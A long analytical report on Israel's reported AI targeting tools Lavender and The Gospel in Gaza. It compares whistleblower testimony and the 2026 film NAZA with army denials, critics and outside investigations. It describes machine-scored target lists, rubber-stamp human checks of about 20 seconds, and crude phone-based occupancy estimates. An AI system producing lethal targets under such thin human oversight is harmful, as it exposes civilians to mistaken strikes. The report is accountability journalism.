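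But families tend to flee together. Of two houses with ten residents each, one might be empty and the other still full. The program would count five people in each, which is correct in total but wrong for both houses. When the limit was five, officers could have bombed either house, although B. remembered that limit as protecting families who were all at home. At a limit of 15, a building with 30 listed residents would have qualified. The error could be even larger when people took in relatives or strangers. One officer said his side had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

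### The bomb and the missing check

Three of the officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants marked by Lavender, to save the more expensive guided ones. C., who worked with several of the automated programs, said that these strikes usually destroyed the whole house on top of everyone inside. The army would not use a guided bomb to kill a junior militant in one flat of a high-rise, so suspects who lived in tower blocks were safer than those in small buildings.

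In previous wars, intelligence staff tried to find out after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. The officers said the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. The air force told staff whether the building had blown up, and staff went on to the next name.

After the original sample, the army could have learned from the strikes how often Lavender was wrong only by finding out whom it had killed. An officer who approved hundreds of strikes on juniors might never have learned of a single mistake. This undermines some of the confidence that the officers expressed in the system, including B.'s statement that its statistical approach had "proven itself".

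### How The Gospel differed

The army used Lavender and the Gospel side by side. Lavender marked people, and an ordinary house became a target because a marked person had entered it. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures that the army believed militants operated from. A reviewer would therefore check the man's identity for a Lavender target and the building's use for a Gospel target.

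The army has been much more open about The Gospel. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the army said the system helped it identify combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Israel had by then hit more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, including at least 3,500 since a truce broke down on 1 December. The army said AI had selected many of its targets but did not publish the share, so these totals do not show how many targets The Gospel produced.

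An error rate for Lavender can't be used to assess The Gospel. A program can correctly identify a weapons store in a building and still lead to a terrible strike if forty people live upstairs.

### Software errors and commanders' choices

On the witnesses' own figures, Lavender's errors account for a fairly small share of the civilian deaths, although they attract the most attention. Suppose 100 strikes hit houses like the one in A.'s example, each with a marked man and ten civilians inside, and kill everyone. If Lavender is wrong about ten of the men, those ten strikes kill 110 civilians, including the men themselves. The other 90 strikes kill 90 militants and 900 civilians, so about 89 per cent of the civilians die in strikes for which Lavender had identified the target correctly. With a 30 per cent error rate, that share would still be about two thirds.

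Those 900 people would have died because commanders decided to treat every junior member as a human target, to attack the men at home, to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each one, and to use bombs that collapsed the house. Commanders were also responsible for some of the mistakes that look like software errors. Lavender marked more policemen when officers lowered the threshold, which they did because commanders demanded more names.

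Abraham writes that thousands of people died "because of the AI program's decisions", but the officers he quotes mostly blame the policy, and none of them attributes most of the deaths to mistaken identity. A. said that, in practice, the principle of proportionality "did not exist". D., another intelligence officer, said that once the army treated every target connected to Hamas as legitimate and approved almost any collateral damage, it was clear that thousands would die. D. thought the core of the policy was assassinating senior commanders, and the old, slow methods could have produced a list of them.

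The army's policy made each strike deadly, and Lavender's main contribution was probably to make far more strikes possible. The army could not have bombed thousands of junior militants at home without knowing who they were, and identifying them by hand would have been slow. C. said that when the army called off an attack, nobody cared, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". B. also described a psychological effect. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted the program more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier."

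### What the film adds

Much of *NAZA* covers the same subjects. According to Insurgente's *Nuevo documental revela sistemas secretos utilizados por Israel en matanzas de civiles* (2026), the film's interviewees again describe AI systems that found large numbers of low-ranking Hamas suspects, whom the army bombed at home at night. Abraham and Szor call this a "house-strike factory" on their Hebrew website. ICS Film reports that 20 expected civilian deaths at some point became the norm, and that an officer in the film admits Lavender was not fully reliable. Both points were in the 2024 report and may have come from the same people.

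The film's most important addition is that its witnesses describe hearing families just before strikes. The 2024 witnesses emphasised how little they knew. They relied on a rough estimate of the number of people in a house, and B. said that in the first week they could not really tell whether families were at home. According to the *Guardian*'s report on the premiere, reposted in part by Mark (2026) in *Israeli whistleblowers say civilian deaths were built into Gaza targeting decisions*, the army hacked phones to locate targets and listened to men talking to their wives and children moments before it killed them all. Abraham and Szor write that one officer knew of hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike while a family was going about its evening, with a television on, someone praying or a baby crying. Asked why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

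The two accounts can be reconciled. A microphone can pick up a baby in the house but miss nine other people who are asleep, so officers could know that they were about to kill a family and still have a poor idea of its size. The accounts may also describe different periods, since the army's methods changed during the war. But the film's version is much harder to excuse, because an officer who has just heard the children cannot say, as one relying on a bad estimate could, that he thought the house was nearly empty.

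The film's witnesses also describe the destruction of whole neighbourhoods where the army estimated that up to 25 per cent of residents were still sheltering. If planners applied the method described in 2024 to an area at 25 per cent, they would have counted five people in a building with 20 residents, but the witnesses have not said that planners did this. The film also includes accounts of soldiers burning homes and of killings at a food distribution site, which have little to do with targeting software.

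Abraham and Szor conclude that the target's presence was incidental in many strikes and that "the killing itself was the point." Most of the officers did not go that far in 2024. D. said the army never explicitly told them the goal was revenge, though both he and A. felt that revenge played a part. B. complained that the limit of five civilians had made it very difficult to attack. If the army had simply aimed to kill families, it would have had no reason to impose such a limit. But B. also said the army raised the limit again. The testimony as a whole is strong evidence that commanders knew their rules would kill large numbers of civilians and kept using them, but weaker evidence that those deaths were the purpose of every strike.

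Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting chain, and that other people used their intelligence and casualty estimates to make the decisions. Screen Daily's *Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor’s wrenching Venice competition film* (2026) likewise describes interviewees who supplied intelligence or technical expertise to the people who ordered the strikes. The objection is fair for those witnesses, but it does not apply to the officer who cleared strikes after listening to families, or to the one in the 2024 report who had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

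### Where the witnesses disagree

The most serious disagreement is about how long the army kept bombing junior militants at home. E., one of the 2024 officers, said that the mass bombing lasted only a week or two at the start of the war and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the army reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another officer said that a few weeks after that, when Israeli brigades were entering Gaza, everyone Lavender had marked was added to the tracking programs. A. remembered the limit of 20 civilians lasting for most of the time he served.

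If E. was right about the whole army, Lavender's lists won general approval just as the strikes they were meant for were ending. That is hard to reconcile with all six officers' statement that Lavender was central to the war. E. may have been describing only his own unit, or only the most intense phase. Two weeks of such strikes would have killed far fewer people and destroyed far fewer homes than two months. The sources also gave other reasons why these strikes ended, among them American pressure and the state of Gaza's homes, most of which were already damaged or destroyed and had been left by their residents.

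The different allowances are less of a problem because B. said the number went up and down, so officers who served in different weeks could honestly remember 15 and 20. Neither described a period when the limit for a junior militant was zero, which the sources said had been the rule in earlier wars.

The officers also judged the system differently. One called the junior militants "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill one, yet he found those strikes more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises just for deterrence. The man who had worked with the training team thought Lavender was selecting civilians because of how its makers had defined Hamas. B. described most of the program's faults but still defended it, which makes his account of the 20-second check more believable.

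## Official denials, critics and the pursuit of the witnesses

The Israeli army confirms that Lavender and The Gospel exist and that its analysts use them when they look for targets, but denies that either system chooses whom or what to attack. The army first responded to the officers' claims about Lavender in April 2024, and responded several more times after *NAZA* opened in September 2026. By October 2026 the prime minister was demanding the prosecution of people who had taken part in the film.

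### What the army said in 2024

The IDF published its full reply to the *Guardian*'s questions about Lavender. The table compares that reply with what the officers said.

| Officers' claim | Army's reply | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants | It is a database, and the army uses no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist | Whether the database contained scores |
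| An officer approved names in about 20 seconds each | Directives require analysts to make independent examinations | How long the examinations took |
| The army made every junior militant a target | Members of armed groups are lawful targets, and legal policy did not change | Whether bombing juniors at home was new |
| A strike on a junior could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Procedures require a separate assessment for each strike | Whether the army set numerical limits |
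| The army used unguided bombs on juniors | Such bombs are standard, and most munitions used in strikes were precision-guided | Which kind it used on juniors |
| "Where's Daddy?" followed men home | There was no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes | Whether the program existed |

The army often answered questions about practice by describing its rules. B. may have broken the directive by spending 20 seconds on a name, or his superiors may have counted listening for a man's voice as an examination. The army did not say that anyone had checked how long analysts took. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, which could still be true if it had bombed three thousand men that way.

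The army flatly denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". If that is right, the officers were wrong about what the software did, and the error rates and thresholds they described make little sense.

The IDF (2024) gave more detail that June in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a paper it last updated on 19 October 2026. The paper describes The Gospel as a tool that combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects that may have a military use for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must examine the basis of the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. This is close to what journalists had reported, except that the army insists on the quality of the human check.

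The paper describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects information about members of armed groups and "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives and distinguishing them from civilians". The army therefore admits that Lavender helps analysts decide who is a militant, which was the officers' main point about its purpose. The remaining dispute is about whether the program itself estimated who was a militant and how much work the analyst did afterwards.

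According to the army, nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he is in the database. An analyst could satisfy that rule by spending a day comparing a man's messages with captured Hamas documents, or perhaps by listening to a single phone call. The army has described its standard operating procedure but has not published the text, so outsiders cannot see how much additional evidence it requires. The paper also refers to the regulations "in force" without specifying whether they were the same in October 2023.

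### What Israeli officers had said earlier

Officers had been less cautious about such systems when they were promoting them. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, described people as the bottleneck in producing targets, whereas the army now presents the analyst as the essential safeguard. Both positions could be sincere, since a commander may want analysts to work faster without wanting to remove them.

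The 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University is harder to reconcile with the denial. "Col. Yoav" said there that his unit had used a rating system in May 2021. In plain terms, that system tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist.

The army might reconcile the two in several ways. It wrote in the present tense that it "does not use" such a system, so it may have retired the one from 2021. It may reserve the word "identify" for an analyst's formal decision, although this would not explain the denial about prediction. Or Lavender may be a database that stores scores produced by a separate program, in which case the army described Lavender accurately but left out the scoring program, which matters more. The lecture is strong evidence that Unit 8200 had the kind of software the officers described, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results in the war that began that October.

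Officials had also boasted about speed. After the fighting in May 2021, Israeli officials spoke of the first "artificial intelligence war", according to Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of ‘artificial intelligence war’*. The article quotes Col. Eli Birenbaum, a department head in the army's digital transformation division, on overcoming shortcomings "to increase our lethality on the battlefield". An article in The Conversation cites an intelligence official who said in 2021 that machine learning systems had sifted data and produced targets. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that IDF sources said AI generated targets much faster than human analysts could.

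In September 2026, by contrast, a military official said that the army did not use AI to produce lists of targets. The difference may be partly one of vocabulary. If a "target" exists only after an officer has approved it, no program can produce one, however many names or buildings it suggests. Earlier officials evidently used the word more loosely. The army's newer definition makes its denial true almost automatically. To judge the human check, it would be more useful to know how many suggestions became targets and how many were rejected by analysts, but the army has published neither figure.

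The army also claims the tools save civilian lives. In a statement to the Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, it said they had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. The army's claim could be true of each decision while total deaths still rose. If better software halved the number of bystanders killed per strike but made four times as many strikes possible, twice as many bystanders would die. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that speed mattered more than accuracy in practice, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

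### The army's answer to *NAZA*

On 11 September 2026, the day after the premiere, the IDF rejected the film's allegations. It said that the interviewees had talked about national and military strategy "clearly beyond the knowledge of junior-level soldiers" and had misused legal terms such as genocide. It also said that humans alone select and approve strikes, and reminded the interviewees that military orders require soldiers to report any violation they witness. Reporting is a reasonable course for a soldier who saw a comrade break the rules, but it offers little help if he believed that the rules themselves were the violation and that his superiors had approved them.

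An unnamed military official made a more precise argument two weeks later in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). He divided targeting into seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Planners choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect.
4. Military lawyers review the plan.
5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
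6. Staff check the latest surveillance before the strike.
7. A separate unit assesses the result.

The official said all the interviewees had worked in stage one. An analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, when planners had later chosen a smaller bomb or residents had left after a warning. If a witness saw only the first estimate, this is a serious objection to any claim they make about how many deaths a commander accepted.

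It weakens the claims about Lavender much less. Scoring people, checking names and listening to phones belong to the first two stages. An analyst who did that work is a better witness to it than the lawyer in stage four, who might see only a finished file. If the file identified the wrong man, the lawyer could review the strike carefully and still approve an attack on him.

It is also unclear how the official knew where the interviewees had worked, since the army had said it could not verify that they had served at all. The official had not seen the film and was relying on press coverage, the directors' public statements and accounts from people who had watched it, including an army representative. The *Guardian* said it was false to describe the 24 as junior officers and that some took part in the final approval of strikes. Their rank matters less here than their job, because a lieutenant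 who checked 50 names a day knows how long a check took, which a general who never used the program may not.

On 1 October the army published seven points in reply to the film, which Ben Kimon (2026) quotes in full in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. In one, the army says that AI has "never independently selected targets to strike". The officers who spoke in 2024 had alleged that people approved the machine's selections too quickly, not that it selected targets independently. Even if a person took only 20 seconds to approve a name, it would still be accurate to say that the AI had not acted independently.

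The army also flatly denies ever planning, approving or carrying out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". It should have written records of any such strike, so a single leaked document could disprove the denial. The denial does not clearly cover the account of a witness who said in 2024 that the army had been prepared to accept about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal.

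The army also denied ignoring the results of its strikes, saying its assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Even 900 reviews would equal only about 4 per cent of the 22,000 targets Israel had hit by early December 2023. That low share does not prove the army ignored the results, because many of the strikes may have harmed no civilians and an assessment need not lead to a review. The officers' claim covered only strikes on junior militants, where they said staff stopped finding out who had died. The army has given no separate figures for those strikes.

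### A limit or a threshold

The army's denial of fixed civilian death tolls depends on the difference between automatically authorising a strike and setting a number above which a more senior commander has to approve it. In the seven points it said its directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a set number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The official who spoke to i24NEWS thought the interviewee had probably misunderstood an approval threshold of this kind.

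Suppose the threshold for a junior militant was 20. A commander could then approve on his own a strike expected to kill 18 civilians, but would have to ask a superior about one expected to kill 25. In both cases someone would still have to decide whether killing this particular man justified the deaths. But A. said in 2024 that officers could use the whole allowance without special permission, and that nobody weighed the value of the individual target. The official and A. could therefore be describing the same number, but they disagree about whether anyone exercised judgement over strikes below it.

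The army's side has come close to confirming that numerical limits on civilian deaths existed. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* refers to a formula for how many civilian deaths were acceptable per Hamas official. The newspaper adds that the army never meant the formula to approve strikes automatically, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. Such cases would show that crews could exercise restraint, but not what commanders did when they already knew a family was in the house.

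Commanders under pressure can approve nearly every strike even when a directive forbids automatic approval. A sample of decisions from October and November 2023 would be useful evidence if it showed the expected deaths, the target's rank and how many strikes commanders refused. If they often rejected strikes on junior targets that were expected to kill ten or fifteen civilians, A.'s account would be wrong as a general description.

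### The critics' case

Some of the critics' objections to *NAZA* do not depend on trusting the army. The fullest list is in *The Real “NAZA”* (O'Donoghue, 2026), from HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media. The group objects to incidents that nobody can identify, leading questions, selective quotation, questionable calculations and the directors' failure to ask the army for a response before release.

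O'Donoghue's best example concerns the International Criminal Court. An interviewee says that his unit tried to thwart Palestinian petitions to the court by finding compromising information about the people behind them. Abraham asks him if he can think of any petitions that were dropped because of his work, and he replies, "Definitely". The film does not name a case, a complainant or a date. A one-word answer to a leading question is weak evidence, and this claim should be easier to document than most, because withdrawn petitions may leave paperwork outside Israel.

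That criticism is fair, but the exchange has nothing to do with targeting software. The same applies to O'Donoghue's complaint that the directors selectively edited remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog. Both criticisms give viewers a reason to be wary of the directors' judgement, and so of their editing elsewhere. They do not show that any statement about Lavender is false, and the main claims about it were in print more than two years before the film.

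The missing details matter more for the software claims, because outsiders cannot measure how often the procedure went wrong without identifiable strikes on wrongly marked men. They can only assess whether the procedure makes sense. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports the army's complaint that the film also cites no directives or records from the time. The *Guardian* says it holds classified documents, so it could answer part of this complaint by publishing extracts, if that would not expose anyone.

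The army's complaint about the right of reply also has merit. It said the filmmakers did not submit their allegations before the premiere and then refused to give it a copy of the film. A list of particular strikes could have helped the army identify the interviewees, but the directors could have sent general questions about civilian death limits or the use of phone microphones, which might have helped them catch mistakes. The army did have a chance to reply about Lavender in 2024, though, and its answer in 2026 was much the same.

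Some critics reject the film's whole approach to its title. Zehavi, who describes collateral damage as her field of expertise, argues in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* that the directors misread careful efforts to protect civilians. The army similarly argues that the laws of war require an estimate of civilian harm, so it is strange to treat the estimate as proof of indifference. They are right that an army that never estimated civilian harm would be worse. But a commander can use an estimate to cancel a strike or to approve one knowing who will die, and the film's witnesses describe the second use.

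Neustein (2026) defends Israel but accepts much of what the army denies. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* describes Lavender as AI that turned masses of intelligence into "actionable targets". She argues that Israel had to use Lavender because it had hostages to rescue, its allies wanted a short war, and analysts could not produce tens of thousands of targets by hand in a few weeks. Without the software, in her view, the army would have had to flatten whole areas.

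Neustein has not said that she worked with Lavender, so her description is not evidence of how it operated. Her argument is still worth taking seriously because it explains why an army might want such a system. But it leaves out the option of attacking fewer people, as Israel had done in earlier wars, when it seldom struck the homes of junior militants. Israel needed tens of thousands of targets because it had decided to pursue every member of Hamas's military wing, and the hostages and the allies' impatience do not by themselves explain that decision.

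Supporters of the film have mainly replied by citing the number of witnesses. Mort, in *The film that's dividing Israel*, accepts that viewers cannot verify the claims, but finds it hard to believe that 24 people telling essentially the same story could be wrong about much of it. She has also heard that a leading Israeli organisation has gathered similar interviews, which would strengthen the case considerably if it found its witnesses without Abraham's help. The 24 accounts alone are weaker evidence than Mort suggests, because they cover different subjects and some of the witnesses may have got their information from the same people. She is more persuasive when she says that the public argument about exact death tolls has distracted from the system the soldiers describe.

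### The rival film

Three Israeli directors, Roy Danino, Hagai Gutman and Ariel Orbuch, quickly made a film in reply, *NAZA: The Real Story*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants*, the film sets out to discredit the anonymous claims. The prime minister's office said the film "features testimonies from soldiers" and refutes "blood libels". On 8 October 2026 Tzipi Hotovely, the head of the government's public diplomacy directorate, gave the directors certificates of appreciation.

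The government's approval does not make those soldiers unreliable, just as the *Guardian*'s involvement does not make Abraham's witnesses unreliable. Soldiers in both films may be telling the truth about different units or different months. A commander who called off strikes to spare civilians can show that the army sometimes did so. To contradict the claims about Lavender, a witness would need to have worked with its output in the autumn of 2023 and to say, for example, that officers spent an hour on each name and rejected a third of them. His account would face the same tests as B.'s, including what he saw himself, whether others confirm it and what he might gain or lose by giving it.

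Soldiers who defend the army can speak more freely than those who accuse it, because they do not risk prosecution by saying that the procedures worked. A government that wanted to settle the matter could therefore authorise several of them to describe the checks in detail.

### Threats against the directors and interviewees

Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, called *NAZA* "an attack on the State of Israel" and promised to fight it with "every tool at our disposal", according to Columbia Journalism Review. He said the army would examine legal action against those involved. Netanyahu proposed laws that would increase defamation damages twentyfold and take citizenship away from anyone who defamed Israeli soldiers. Crowds gathered outside the Szor family's home, where some chanted for the death penalty and called for demolishing the directors' houses.

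Israel's culture minister, Miki Zohar, asked the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, to investigate the two directors for alleged treason, i24NEWS reported in *Miki Zohar asks Shin Bet to investigate Yuval Abraham, Rachel Szor* (2026). He thought it "very possible" that an investigation would uncover more serious crimes and that the directors might go to prison. He also wanted the agency to find out who had supplied the documents and how, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli Culture Minister calls for Shin Bet investigation into sources* (2026).

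Reports from mid-September disagree about whether the army had begun an investigation. On 15 September, Israel National News' *IDF turns to Shin Bet in 'Naza' investigation* (2026) said that the army's Information Security Department was already investigating, including in several units suspected of supplying material. The same day, Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*, reported that the army was examining testimony from Unit 8200 and that the Shin Bet was waiting for a formal request, which would follow a legal review. But according to Columbia Journalism Review, *Haaretz* reported that the Shin Bet had approached the army and learned that there was no investigation, because officials had not seen the film. The reports may refer to different things, since an internal search for leaks could have started before the army decided whether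 to open a formal investigation into the film.

Netanyahu went further on 11 October, when he wrote to Zamir, the Shin Bet's director David Zini and the attorney-general Gali Baharav-Miara to ask for a comprehensive investigation of the film's participants. The Jerusalem Post reports that he wanted them prosecuted for severe information security offences, criminal defamation and damage to Israel's diplomatic and security interests. Público's *Netanyahu pide "investigar y procesar" a los participantes del documental 'NAZA'* (2026) reported the letter the same evening. Two days later, the headline of Euronews' *Benjamin Netanyahu orders prosecution of 'NAZA' documentary interviewees* (2026) called the letter an order, which overstates it, because the attorney-general heads Israel's prosecution service and the prime minister cannot bring charges himself. It is unclear whether Baharav-Miara has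 acted on the request.

Of the proposed charges, defamation would mean that the interviewees spread damaging falsehoods, while an information security offence would mean that at least some of what they disclosed was real and secret. The government could pursue both, since one interview can contain a true secret and a false accusation. But to prove a leak, prosecutors would probably have to tell a judge, perhaps behind closed doors, which documents or statements were genuine. Hale's prosecution similarly confirmed that the American slides were genuine.

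On 3 November Maj. Gen. Itai Ofir, the army's chief legal officer, called the film's allegations of war crimes disconnected from reality while describing investigations into the Gaza war that were still under way (Ben Kimon 2026, *‘The film distorts reality’*). In September the army had told the interviewees to report violations so that it could consider investigating them. A soldier considering such a report now knows that the army's top lawyer has publicly dismissed the film's allegations and that the prime minister wants the people who made them prosecuted.

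## Checking the testimony against other evidence

Three American news organisations have investigated Israeli targeting without Abraham's involvement. The New York Times published its findings on 26 December 2024, the Washington Post three days later and the Associated Press (AP) in February 2025. Abraham and Szor's Hebrew website lists all three separately from the Local Call investigations that the two directors based their film on.

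The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 people who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. Even if those 25 included all six Lavender officers, at least 19 would be new sources. The Post's reporters, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted, spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. The AP's *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) draws on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. All three investigations appeared after the Lavender report, so their sources could have read it.

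### Machine-made lists

Three people told the Post that Lavender gave each person a score for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Their account contradicts the army's claim that Lavender is simply a database. They said a score could rise if someone was named in Hamas files. They also confirmed that Lavender used signs Abraham had taken from the 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

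The Times and the Post also support the officers' account of why the army wanted so many names. According to Common Dreams' summary of the Times investigation, the air force "raced through" a database of hundreds of carefully vetted militants and sites, and the military then came under pressure to find thousands more. Two people told the Post that the army used The Gospel to refill its list.

Some of the evidence on speed comes from the army's leaders. Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. Kohavi was boasting, and his figures predate the war, but he spoke under his own name about a system he had promoted. In November 2023 the army announced that The Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The Post gave no total for the people Lavender marked, so the figure of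 37,000 still depends on Abraham's sources.

### How long a check took

According to the Post, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from The Gospel or Lavender. The shortest time is nine times B.'s 20 seconds. The range covers buildings as well as people, so it does not disprove his account of his own routine, but it is a good reason not to treat 20 seconds as typical.

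Two people told the Post that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

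The last point repeats what B. had said eight months earlier, so it adds little. The rule about two pieces of intelligence is more useful because it is new and specific. It also qualifies the Lavender report, in which officers said they could adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence. According to the Post, the army still required one piece of evidence from a human source, at least some of the time, but some soldiers skipped it. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work," one source said.

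A former senior official told the Post that reports to commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. This weakens the army's argument that later stages of the process would catch mistakes, because a commander who did not know a name had come from a program had no reason to question it more closely.

A longer check would not have caught every mistake either. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew cause targeting errors. The file on a suspect showed whom he had called and when, but an analyst had to take an extra step to hear the call or read a translation. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. The Post separately learned of an internal audit that found some of the army's language software misinterpreted Arabic slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word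 for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this use from references to the fruit.

The AP reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack. The army used these products heavily for transcription and translation, and an officer said that soldiers could cross-check the results with the in-house targeting systems. But the increase is weaker evidence about targeting than it seems, because the data do not specify which OpenAI models the army used and a large multiple is easy to reach from a small base. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought access to its models through Microsoft's cloud service.

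### Families at home

The Times confirmed the policy change behind the strikes on homes. According to GDN Online, an order issued immediately after the Hamas attack allowed the military to hit rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside.

The soldier who spoke to the Post said the army also obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not explain, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the men were still active. He said commanders accepted that relatives in the photographs might die too. His account is closer to what the film's witnesses said about listening to families than to the 2024 officers' complaint that they could not tell who was inside.

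Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but it did not explain how it had confirmed this and could not establish any other technical details.

Casualty records are the best outside check on these claims. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, collects names from relatives' social media posts, photographs of body bags and other local sources. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents that killed at least 5,139 civilians in Gaza between 7 and 31 October 2023. Some 88 per cent of them died with at least one relative. More than nine in ten of the women and children died in residential buildings. On average, a named civilian died alongside 14 family members, compared with eight in the fighting of May 2021. The increase is probably due in part to extended families gathering in the homes they thought safest.

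These records are very strong evidence that Israeli strikes killed large numbers of families at home, but much weaker evidence of whom the army was trying to kill. Airwars found public evidence of a dead militant in only 26 of the 606 incidents, about 4 per cent. Militants may also have died in some of the others, because Airwars assumes that a dead person was a civilian unless it finds evidence otherwise, and relatives may not disclose that a man belonged to Hamas. Airwars also leaves out strikes that killed only militants. Where the record shows no militant, the man targeted may have been out or may not have been a militant, his family may have kept quiet about his membership, or the army may have been aiming at a tunnel.

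The records also cannot show that software picked the target. The officers said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so more than half of the 25 days Airwars covered came before that. Airwars has separately identified nearly 3,000 civilians killed in the first 17 days. Lavender was then still an auxiliary tool or had only just been approved, so the bombing policy is a better explanation for most of these early deaths.

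Even the force that carried out a strike may not know whether software was involved. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. An official had said that machine learning helped identify the targets of the American strikes that night. Two years later, a military spokesperson first told reporters that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) includes his brother's account and describes the Pentagon's letter of condolence. Reporters with this much information could not learn what had put the car on a target list, so a list of the dead in Gaza will not show how targets there were selected.

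Action on Armed Violence, a British group that publishes a yearly monitor of explosive violence, faces the same limit. In October 2026 it joined the argument over the film with *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel's bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026), which separated what was new from what was already known.

### How many civilians the army would accept

According to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the Times reported that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, the number A. remembered. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, told the Post the figure was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, the number B. remembered. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army who spoke under his own name, said that in 2014 the army had accepted one civilian death for a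 high-level militant. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

It is therefore hard to doubt that limits of roughly this size existed. But the Times report, as Reuters summarised it, does not settle whether officers weighed each strike below the limit, as the army says, or routinely used the whole allowance, as A. said.

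The limit also depended on an estimate of who was in the building. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the Times described a "crude statistical model". The soldier who spoke to the Post said his unit used one to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated how many people were in the district by counting phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and a commander could decide whether to bomb.

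This resembles the method Abraham's officers had described, and it adds a source for the estimate of how many people had left. The soldier pointed out that the program missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Dead batteries were common because Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity. Suppose 5,000 of a district's usual 10,000 residents are still there. If half of them have no working phone and the program does not correct for this, it will count 2,500 people and show the district as green even though half its residents remain.

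The film's witnesses also mention neighbourhoods where up to 25 per cent of residents remained. The Post had already published that figure 21 months before the premiere. A witness could have read it there, or the soldier could have spoken to both the Post and the filmmakers.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found evidence that does not depend on soldiers' testimony, in data that the Israeli army had apparently left by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each block's population, recent civilian movements and the number of attacks so far. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census, and the recorded troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch thought the data belonged to systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm, but it could not definitively confirm where the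 data came from or how the army used it.

Airwars' figures help show how often strikes approached the limits. Of the 551 incidents in October 2023 in which civilians died, 195 killed at least ten and 65 killed at least 20. About two thirds killed fewer than ten, so a death toll of 20 was common but not typical. According to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the Times also used Airwars' data when it cited 136 strikes that each killed at least 15, so the two should count as one source on this point.

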